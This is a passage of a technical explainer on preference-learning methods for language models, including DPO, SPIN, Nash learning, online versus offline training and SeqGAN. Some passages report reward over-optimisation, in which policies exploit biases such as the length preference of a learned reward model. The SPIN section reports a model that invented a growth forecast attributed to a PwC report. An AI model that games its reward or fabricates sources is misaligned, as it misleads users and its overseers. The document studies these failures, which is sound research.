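This is the reward model's loss, except that the scores now come from the policy. The implicit reward of a response is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. For the policy to predict a 73% chance that the winner is preferred when β = 0.1, the winner's implicit reward must exceed the loser's by 1. The odds of the winner against the loser must therefore be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what they are under the reference model. If both responses have 100 tokens, the policy can achieve this by making each of the winner's tokens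 only about 5% more likely and each of the loser's about 5% less likely.

The substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt, which does not affect preferences between responses to that prompt. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF.

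DPO and RLHF can differ when data is limited. Suppose people compared response A with response B but never judged response C. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to C. In RLHF, the policy would sample C during training, and both the reward model's score and the KL penalty would then apply to it.

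### What DPO removes

DPO trains the policy using only a frozen reference model and a file of comparisons, with no separate reward model, critic or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that β · log Z(x) acts as a value for the prompt, and that policy gradients can be very noisy without such a baseline. PPO has to learn this baseline with a critic. DPO needs no critic because it subtracts one response's score from another's for the same prompt, which cancels any term that depends only on the prompt, including β · log Z(x).

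The gradient shows what each update does. With r̂ for the implicit reward, a gradient step moves the parameters along

β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) )

The σ factor is ½ at the start, when every implicit reward is zero. It falls to 0.12 when the winner's implicit reward is higher by 2 and rises to 0.88 when the loser's is higher by 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. In the original experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

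Cai (2025) observes in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that, apart from the weighting factor, DPO's gradient is the REINFORCE formula with a reward of +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and a baseline of zero. But REINFORCE needs samples from the current policy, and DPO's responses come from a fixed dataset, so DPO's gradient is not a policy gradient despite having the same form. DPO therefore does not support the LessWrong chain from preference learning through actor-critic methods to GANs.

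DPO's original results were good for their time. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO baselines varied in quality. For the dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues used a public PPO model and couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the untuned model.

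### The policy as a Q-function

The derivation above treats a whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) repeated the derivation with each token as an action and concluded that a DPO policy is also a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after each possible next token.

With a KL penalty, the best policy chooses tokens according to

π(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β ), where V(s) = β · log of the sum over all tokens a of exp( Q(s, a)/β )

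Here Q already includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A language model uses the same kind of formula to turn its final-layer outputs, called logits, into token probabilities. The logits of any language model can therefore be read as the optimal Q-values for some reward function. This is true even if the model was never trained on human preferences, so calling the logits Q-values is not very informative by itself. DPO adjusts the logits until the reward function they imply agrees with people's choices.

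The useful part is what each token's implicit reward turns out to measure:

β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text after adding the token. This is an advantage. It has the same form as the discriminator's score in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and for the same reason it contains value estimates. Adding it up over a response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V at the prompt. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so that last value cancels too and the result is the DPO loss again.

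DPO therefore learns some of what a critic would learn, without training one or using value estimates in its updates. The values it learns are those of the best policy for the implied reward, whereas PPO's critic predicts how well the current policy will do.

Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the token scores make sense using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. In one example, a job applicant had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. When they changed the summary to say $250,000 and a management position, the scores for those words stood out, while the other scores stayed much the same. The model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a qualitative check of a few examples.

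Another experiment used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step instead of following one. If the policy's probabilities encode reward and value, searching for likely responses is the same as searching for highly rewarded ones. Keeping five candidates improved the win rate by 10% to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign of over-optimisation. So a DPO policy can have exploitable errors even though its training involved no search for them.

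The same analysis explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely during training. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward equals −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often create the reference model by SFT on the preferred responses. If the model matches the distribution of those responses well, their probabilities have to fall on average, and those of the rejected responses fall further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has judged.

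### SPIN

DPO can't be used directly on demonstrations without comparisons. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, a method that builds comparisons from demonstrations. The current model first answers each prompt in its SFT dataset. SPIN assumes the dataset's answer is better than the model's own, trains the model on these pairs, and repeats the process with the new model.

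Chen and colleagues derive this as a game. One player acts as a discriminator, assigning scores that separate reference answers from the old model's. The other looks for a policy whose answers score well, with a KL penalty for moving away from the old model. If π_t is the old model, f is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty, the second player's best policy is proportional to π_t · exp(f/λ).

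They then allow only scores of the form f = λ · log( π / π_t ), where π is another language model. The best policy for such a score is π itself. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the next generator, and one network does both jobs. For a reference answer y and an answer y′ from the old model, the loss is

loss = −log σ( λ · log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − λ · log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) )

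This is DPO's loss with the previous model as the reference. At λ = 1, the score is also the log-odds of the discriminator that Finn and colleagues proposed for GANs, with a language model in place of the reward network. Their reward network needed an estimate of Z and a separate policy to sample from. SPIN needs neither, because a language model already assigns probabilities that sum to one and can generate its own samples.

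If training finds the exact minimum in each round, the next model is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · ( p(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^(1/λ)

where p is the distribution of the reference data. Once the model matches p, the ratio is 1 everywhere and nothing changes. That is also where a GAN stops. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the vague, adequate and excellent responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the human data had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One round of SPIN at λ = 2 gives 0.55, 0.30 and 0.14. As with the GAN, the excellent response becomes rarer, and the average true reward falls from 0.7 to 0.59.

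A fixed point is useful only if training reaches it. Apart from rescaling, each exact round multiplies the gap between log π_t and log p by 1 − 1/λ. The gap halves at λ = 2 and disappears at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 it becomes nine times as large and changes sign. One exact round at λ = 0.1 would raise the vague response's probability from 50% to 91%, past its target of 60%, and later rounds would swing even further. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for most of their experiment, but their runs improved steadily, presumably because two passes through the data at a low learning rate stopped well short of the exact minimum.

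### How far SPIN improved a model

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on 200,000 conversations and ran four rounds with 50,000 of the prompts. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks and individual scores on three of them, which test mathematics (GSM8K), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
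|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 comparisons | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

More SFT made the starting model slightly worse, while SPIN raised its average score by another five points using data the model had already seen. By the second round, SPIN scored higher than a DPO model trained on comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. Running DPO after the last round of SPIN raised the average again, to 64.05, so the comparisons contained information that the demonstrations did not.

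The gains had nearly stopped by the fourth round. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was reaching its limit, and they acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits how well the method can perform. But they had also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes make updates smaller, which partly explains the plateau.

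The paper describes the reference answers as human, but the dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. SPIN therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one, which leaves much more room for improvement than imitating ordinary human writing might. This is an old result from a small model, and it does not establish how a strong model would respond to the same training.

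The sample answers suggest that the implicit discriminator picked up on disclaimers, which are easy to recognise, but not on the caution behind them. For a question about the economic growth of the English town of Horsham, the reference answer said that it had no access to current data and recommended official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer about lacking recent data, but it then gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year and attributed it to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC.

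### Preferences that form a cycle

DPO and RLHF both assume that a single number can describe how good a response is. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It trains a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.

They give an example with three responses (brief, detailed and funny) and three equally large groups of people. The first group prefers detailed to brief, the second prefers brief to funny, and the third prefers funny to detailed. For the other two pairs, each group has no preference and picks at random. Detailed then beats brief with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, and the other pairs work the same way. Each row of the table gives one response's chance of winning against the others.

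| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Detailed | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Funny | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

No reward function can rank detailed above brief, brief above funny, and funny above detailed. If people compare all the pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every response the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair. If they never compare funny with detailed, the fit puts detailed first and funny last. The inferred reward therefore depends on which pairs people compared.

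Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P( π preferred to π′ )

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A policy that always writes brief answers loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes detailed answers, and every other fixed choice has the same weakness. The equilibrium is to write each kind of answer a third of the time. Any response then wins exactly half of its comparisons against the mixture. (Researchers had studied this solution before language models, under names such as the von Neumann winner.)

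The equilibrium also changes less abruptly than the best policy for a reward. Suppose the first group shrinks to 30.3% of people and the other two grow to 34.8% each. Brief responses now get a slightly higher reward than the others, so a policy that only maximises reward writes only brief responses, even though people prefer detailed ones to brief ones 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy still writes all three kinds, with brief and detailed responses at 34.8% each and funny ones at 30.3%.

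A KL penalty narrows this difference considerably. The fitted rewards are about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. If the reference model produces all three equally often, RLHF with β = 0.1 would produce them roughly 44%, 24% and 32% of the time. With β = 1, each would stay close to a third.

Even when preferences have no cycles, winning comparisons is a different goal from earning a high average reward. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the average reward but loses about 58% of its comparisons with the first under the Bradley-Terry model. If a policy can always write the best response, both goals lead to that response.

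### One policy playing both sides

Training a GAN requires two networks, but training for this game requires only one policy, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The game is symmetric, since each player's win is the other's loss and both choose from the same responses. Two copies of a policy that start out identical and follow the same update rule get the same feedback and remain identical, so there is no reason to store the second.

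In practice, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the preference model compares them in pairs. The reward for each response is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Swamy and colleagues found that this method learned from fewer samples than training with a reward model did, but they tested it on simulated control tasks, not language.

Swamy and colleagues describe their method as avoiding adversarial training. It doesn't use a second network, but its reward still changes as the policy changes, as in a GAN. For example, detailed answers might win most often while the policy writes mostly brief ones, and funny answers might start to win once it has switched to detailed ones. If brief answers beat funny ones, the policy can cycle among the three. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, not to the last one.

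Munos and colleagues address the circling with Nash-MD, a method in which the policy plays against a blend of its current version and the reference model. They proved that, in an idealised version that stores every response's probability in a table, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty.

They then trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The first column gives each policy's opponent during training, and the percentages show how often PaLM 2 Large preferred the trained policy to the SFT model and to an RLHF policy.

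| Opponent | Preferred to SFT | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model, unchanged | 94.3 | 14.8 |
| Blend, 75% weight on SFT | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| Blend, 50% weight on SFT | 98.5 | 50.1 |
| Blend, 37.5% weight on SFT | 98.7 | 56.1 |
| Blend, 25% weight on SFT | 98.9 | 51.9 |
| Blend, 12.5% weight on SFT | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| The current policy | 98.3 | 48.9 |

A fixed opponent limits how much a policy can learn. The policy trained against the SFT model learned to beat it 94% of the time and then had little left to learn, while RLHF kept improving. A policy trained only against itself did about as well as RLHF, and one trained against the best blend of itself and the SFT model did better.

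The best blend's lead deserves some caution because scores rise and fall between neighbouring settings, which suggests that differences of several points may be noise. Munos and colleagues also did not tune the methods thoroughly, and the RLHF policy learned from a different kind of model. They say they did not aim to show that one method is better.

The preference model also stays fixed while the policy trains against it. If it is biased toward long or confident answers, both sides of the game can learn to exploit that bias, and competition might speed this up.

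### Comparing the opponents

| | Opponent | When the opponent changes | Source of the standard | Ideal end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Never | People's recorded choices | The RLHF optimum |
| SPIN | The previous round's model | Once per round | Reference answers | The distribution of the reference data |
| Nash learning | The current policy or a blend | Continually | A preference model | A policy that no other beats more than half the time |
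| GAN | A separate discriminator | Continually | Reference data | The distribution of the reference data |

Of these preference-style methods, only SPIN labels answers by where they came from, so only its objective is close to a GAN's. Like APO, it therefore penalises the model's answers even when they are better than the reference. In Nash learning, the better answer wins regardless of its source, which makes the game closer to AlphaGo's self-play, except that a learned preference model decides the winner instead of the rules of Go.

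### Self-play and simpler online training

It is less clear that the game adds much to ordinary training on fresh comparisons. Online methods and self-play both sample two responses from the current policy, get a judgment on which is better and update the policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple self-play policy gradient is equivalent to the online version of IPO, a relative of DPO that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model.

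Any advantage would therefore have to come from further changes to the game. The 2025 paper proves that the simple method converges with high probability, but also identifies a possible stability problem. Its remedy, Nash Prox, puts the self-play updates inside a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier problems, each with a penalty for moving too far from the last solution. Like Nash-MD's blended opponent, this makes the policy and its copy change more slowly in response to each other.

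In the PaLM 2 comparisons, the best blend beat plain self-play 59% of the time. This is some evidence that a steadier opponent helps, but it comes from one summarisation task with one AI judge.

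## If these methods all reduce to maximum likelihood, why would reinforcement learning help?

Reinforcement learning can help because two methods with the same theoretical optimum may still produce different policies in practice. Under certain assumptions, RLHF and direct likelihood training have the same optimum, and sampling from the policy adds no information about human preferences beyond what the comparisons already contain. Yet training on the policy's own responses usually works better than training on a fixed set of responses. This may be because judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. The evidence for this is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations, including the simpler one that fresh samples expose the current policy's mistakes.

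### Why sampling adds no information about preferences

Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of summaries. A developer can train the policy on those choices directly, as DPO does, or fit a reward model and use it to score new summaries from the policy. The reward model's scores depend only on the 10,000 choices and the pre-trained network it started from, so scoring another million summaries adds no information about what people want.

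*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this objection on the data-processing inequality, the result from information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. On this view, fitting a reward model first can only lose information about people's preferences.

The objection applies to RLHF with a fixed reward model, but not when people label new responses between rounds or a verifier checks each new answer, because those labels and checks add information.

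### When RLHF and likelihood training give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues treat a policy's log-probability for a response as a reward. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a way to train the policy directly on comparisons:

loss = −log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) )

This is DPO's loss without the reference model and with β = 1. They proved that RLHF produces the same policy under these assumptions:

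- The reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policies' log-probabilities.
- Both stages of RLHF, and the direct method, reach their exact optimum, and each optimum is unique.
- The reinforcement learning stage maximises reward plus entropy, with no reference model.

The proof starts with the reward model. It minimises the same loss over the same set of functions as direct training, so both arrive at the same function. If π_mle is the policy from direct training, the fitted reward is

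r(x, y) = log π_mle(y | x)

The reinforcement learning stage then searches for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to exp(r). That distribution is π_mle, because exp(r) equals π_mle and its probabilities already sum to one. The policy can match it exactly, so RLHF also ends at π_mle.

For example, suppose there are two responses, A and B, and people prefer A 73% of the time. Direct training gives A a probability of 0.73. A reward model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, which makes A e times as likely as B under the best policy, so A's probability is again 0.73.

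A similar theorem covers DPO with a reference model if we also assume that the network can represent the best of all possible policies for each loss. The fitted reward r is then log(π_dpo / π_ref), and multiplying π_ref by exp(r) gives back π_dpo. If the reference model wrote A 20% of the time in the example, both methods would raise that to about 40%.

These theorems hold for any number of comparisons, but a unique optimum is unlikely when there are few. With one comparison per prompt, a large network can order every pair correctly and then keep lowering the loss by widening the margins. Many networks fit almost equally well, and the theorems don't determine which one training will find.

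Swamy and colleagues also proved that SPIN has the same average update as SFT when it uses a linear loss and samples from the current policy, because those samples contribute the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. The version that Chen and colleagues tested used a logistic loss and samples from the previous round's model, so the proof does not contradict its gains.

### The gap between online and offline training

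Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses sampled from the policy during training. To compare them, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO to train the offline policy on people's comparisons of summaries. For the online policy, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

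The online and offline policies started from the same SFT model and trained with the same loss, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training with no new human comparisons also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

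The experiment controls well for the choice of algorithm, but it is "online" only in a weak sense. To save computation, the researchers sampled all responses once from the starting policy instead of continuing to sample as the policy changed.

They then tested several explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Both methods used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained |
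| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were also more accurate on familiar kinds of responses, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

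Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that some of these factors may contribute. They doubt that the policy's own samples have any special value, mainly because of the data-processing inequality.

Reinforcement learning can still help because samples from the policy show which responses it is currently likely to produce, even though they contain no information about what people prefer. DPO can let the policy drift towards responses that nobody has judged. A reward model can score those responses, and training on the scores can correct the drift.

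One of the paper's own results fits this alternative. When the offline comparisons came from the SFT model, online training that started from the same model lost most of its advantage and only roughly matched offline DPO. In that case, both methods were learning from the same policy's samples.

### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving one. If the reward is a simple function, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then find a policy that maximises it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

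The reward model and the policy usually have the same architecture, so it's not obvious why the reward model would learn a simpler function. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large networks tend to learn simple functions when those fit the data. They also use the result that a DPO policy is a Q-function, which means it has to represent, at every token, how well the response could still turn out, while a reward model only has to score the finished response.

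One test of whether summaries are easier to judge than to write used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several samples. Reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as those of the same size, and larger ones did no better.

If their explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In the first of their two tests, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online training raised the win rate of an offline DPO policy by only about one percentage point.

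The second test replaced the preference judgments with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A reward model would need access to the reference summary to compute this score, and a policy with the same access could copy the reference. Online training did not improve the score. The policy still had room to improve, because an extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

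Both results match the prediction, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word answers also give a policy fewer ways to produce unfamiliar text. ROUGE-L depends on a reference that the reward model isn't given for new prompts, so the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons, but it remained with the full dataset.

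### Can a policy judge answers that it can't write?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. It compares ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards that DPO uses, which come from a policy's log-probabilities. If learning to judge through a policy required learning to write, implicit rewards should do badly on problems where writing is much harder than judging.

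A test of this idea used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are generally hard to find but easy to check. A policy with a billion parameters never generated a correct route, even though it learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

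This is possible because an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, and the response can remain very unlikely. If the reference model gives all correct routes together a probability of one in a trillion, a reward margin of 1 at β = 0.1 requires making them at most 22,000 times as likely, so the policy would still write a correct route only about twice in 100 million attempts.

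Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit rewards are weak because they depend on exact wording. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another phrase with the same meaning. In a test with statements of agreement and disagreement, ordinary and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

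These findings are about how accurately a model ranks responses, not how well a trained policy writes. They don't rule out that a simple reward makes RLHF more efficient, but they show that reward models can have an advantage over DPO for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of writing.

### Limited models and limited data

The equivalence with a reference model also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens without this assumption, given unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They measured performance as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

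| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

In the second case, RLHF has the true reward and can find the best policy the network can represent. DPO fits people's choices as closely as the network allows, which can lead to a different policy. Online DPO can't always close this gap. When neither model is expressive enough but both can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

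This is a different explanation of the summarisation results. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to disappear with enough data, but if the policy has limited capacity, the gap could persist however much data is added. A gap that stays constant as the dataset grows is compatible with either explanation.

Shi and colleagues also found a gap that comes from limited data. In their example, a policy writes two tokens, and only k of d features affect the reward for the first. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can fall to roughly k · log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d / n once n is large enough. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's figure is about a fourteenth of DPO's, ignoring constants. DPO can't benefit from the simple reward because its policy also has to learn the value of what comes next, which can depend on all the features.

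The reward model only gets this advantage if its training method looks for a solution with few relevant features, which ordinary training does not do explicitly. Still, experiments with GPT-2 Large were consistent with the advantage. As the researchers cut the data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000, ordinary reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did. In other experiments that also matched the theory, RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and lost to it when they weakened the reward model instead.

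### Reinforcement learning as distribution matching

The RLHF objective equals a constant minus β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ), where π_opt is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) used this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* to show that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is also distribution matching. The reward and the reference model define the target distribution, π_opt, and training moves the policy towards it.

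They compared it with methods that let developers choose the target p directly and minimise the opposite divergence, KL( p ‖ π ). A developer could require that half of all generated biographies be about women, for example, which no reward for a single biography can express. These methods move the policy's parameters along

E over y from π [ ( p(y) / π(y) ) · ∇ log π(y) ]

This looks like REINFORCE with p/π as the reward. But if the policy can produce every response that the target can, the average of p/π over the policy's responses is always 1, so changing the policy can't increase it. Subtracting 1 as a baseline gives a positive weight to responses that the policy produces too rarely and a negative weight to those it produces too often. A GAN's discriminator gives similar feedback.

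The two divergences penalise different errors. The forward divergence, KL( p ‖ π ), averages over the target and becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the target includes. The reverse divergence, KL( π ‖ p ), averages over the policy's own responses, so the penalty for leaving out part of the target is much smaller. As *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) explains, a model too limited to fit the whole target will spread its probability over all of it under the forward divergence and concentrate on one part under the reverse.

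In an invented example, the target contains formal and casual answers in equal numbers and very few that confusingly mix the two styles. The network can represent only two policies:

| | Target | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Casual | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Confused mixture | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL from the target | 0 | 0.42 | 1.57 |
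| Reverse KL from the target | 0 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The forward divergence favours the broad policy, although 40% of its answers are confused. The reverse divergence favours the narrow one, which writes well but almost never casually. SFT minimises the forward divergence from its demonstrations, while RLHF minimises the reverse divergence from π_opt. A limited policy may therefore write better answers after RLHF, at the cost of variety. (DPO also minimises a forward divergence, but only over people's choices between pairs, so it doesn't have to cover every good response.)

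The direction of the divergence matters little when the policy can get close to its target. *TMPO* (2026), a method for tuning diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a forward divergence of 0.02 keeps every probability within 0.1 of its target. The same bound holds for the reverse divergence.

A policy that fits its target perfectly can still lack variety if the target does. In RLVR with a KL penalty, every correct answer gets the same reward, so the optimal policy raises the probability of each by the same factor. If the reference model uses one correct method 100 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. *SAGE* (2026) identifies this dependence on the reference model as a reason RLVR neglects unusual lines of reasoning.

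The reverse divergence can also help a model keep what it already knows. SFT can forget old skills even though it has to cover its whole target, because that target is the new data, which may contain none of those skills. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that SFT can pull probability away from old behaviour to cover new examples, while reinforcement learning can shift the responses it samples and leave the rest largely intact.

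### How often does the policy need fresh samples?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they synced the model that generates training responses with the latest policy. Offline DPO used the starting model throughout, online DPO synced after every update, and semi-online DPO synced at longer intervals. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separate policies for mathematics and general instructions, using a verifier to score the mathematics responses and an existing reward model to score the others.

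The first two columns of results give accuracy on mathematics problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model follows instructions, using AI judges.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
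| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on every test, by 30 points on AlpacaEval, but training often didn't need to be fully online. In mathematics, training on responses from a copy of the policy up to 100 updates old worked as well as training on responses from the latest version. With the reward model, refreshing the copy only every 100 updates made training too unstable. GRPO and online DPO performed similarly in mathematics, and each won one of the instruction tests, so the choice of loss mattered less than using reasonably recent responses.

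The offline and online policies in this comparison learned from the same verifier or reward model, so better judging can't easily explain the gap between them. They differed mainly in which version of the policy wrote the responses. In mathematics, however, the verifier also gave the online policy new information about its latest answers.

The instruction scores may overstate the improvement in quality, because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this effect by adjusting for length when they chose which version of each policy to test, and the AlpacaEval scores also correct for length. In mathematics, the online policies became much less varied in their choice of tokens. Offline DPO showed no such loss of variety, but the researchers measured variety on responses from the starting model,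 so they could have missed it.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why, in theory, fresh responses might help. Each update can improve how well the policy's samples cover good responses, which makes the next comparisons more informative. In a simplified setting with large enough batches, on-policy DPO approaches the best policy exponentially fast, while any method limited to samples from the initial policy is slower. This setting assumes new preference data in each round, so the result does not answer the objection about a fixed reward model.

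*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the mismatch between the responses a policy learns from and those it later generates. As the policy moves away from the reference model, offline methods restrain it less. The paper proposes reweighting the offline responses to estimate what on-policy training would do.

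Online training can also do worse. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same external reward model. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The paper attributes the difference to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the model's scores only once, to label a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues' findings on over-optimisation make this explanation plausible, but the comparison alone does not establish it.

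## Why did GANs fail to train language models from scratch?

Text GANs performed worse than ordinary likelihood training mainly because the generator learned slowly from the discriminator's rewards and its output became less varied. A 2016 text GAN appeared to beat likelihood training on tests that measured the quality of its samples but not their variety. When researchers measured both, likelihood-trained models did better. A 2019 GAN trained without a likelihood phase narrowed the gap but did not close it. All these models were tiny by current standards, so the experiments don't show how well a much larger text GAN would perform.

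### How SeqGAN trained a generator

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2016) aimed to fix exposure bias, a weakness of likelihood training. During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it. When it generates text, it has to continue its own output, and one odd word can lead to text unlike anything in its training. A GAN's generator also continues its own text during training, which removes the mismatch.

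SeqGAN's generator was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary. The discriminator was a convolutional network that estimated the probability that a complete sequence was real. The discriminator's gradient could not pass back through discrete tokens to the generator, so Yu and colleagues used this probability as a reward and updated the generator with REINFORCE.

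SeqGAN gave each token its own reward by having the generator finish the sequence several times from that token and averaging the discriminator's scores for the results. VinePPO later applied the same kind of sampling to reasoning steps. Sampling this way takes a lot of computation. With 16 completions per token, a 20-token sequence needs 304 completions, since the last token needs none.

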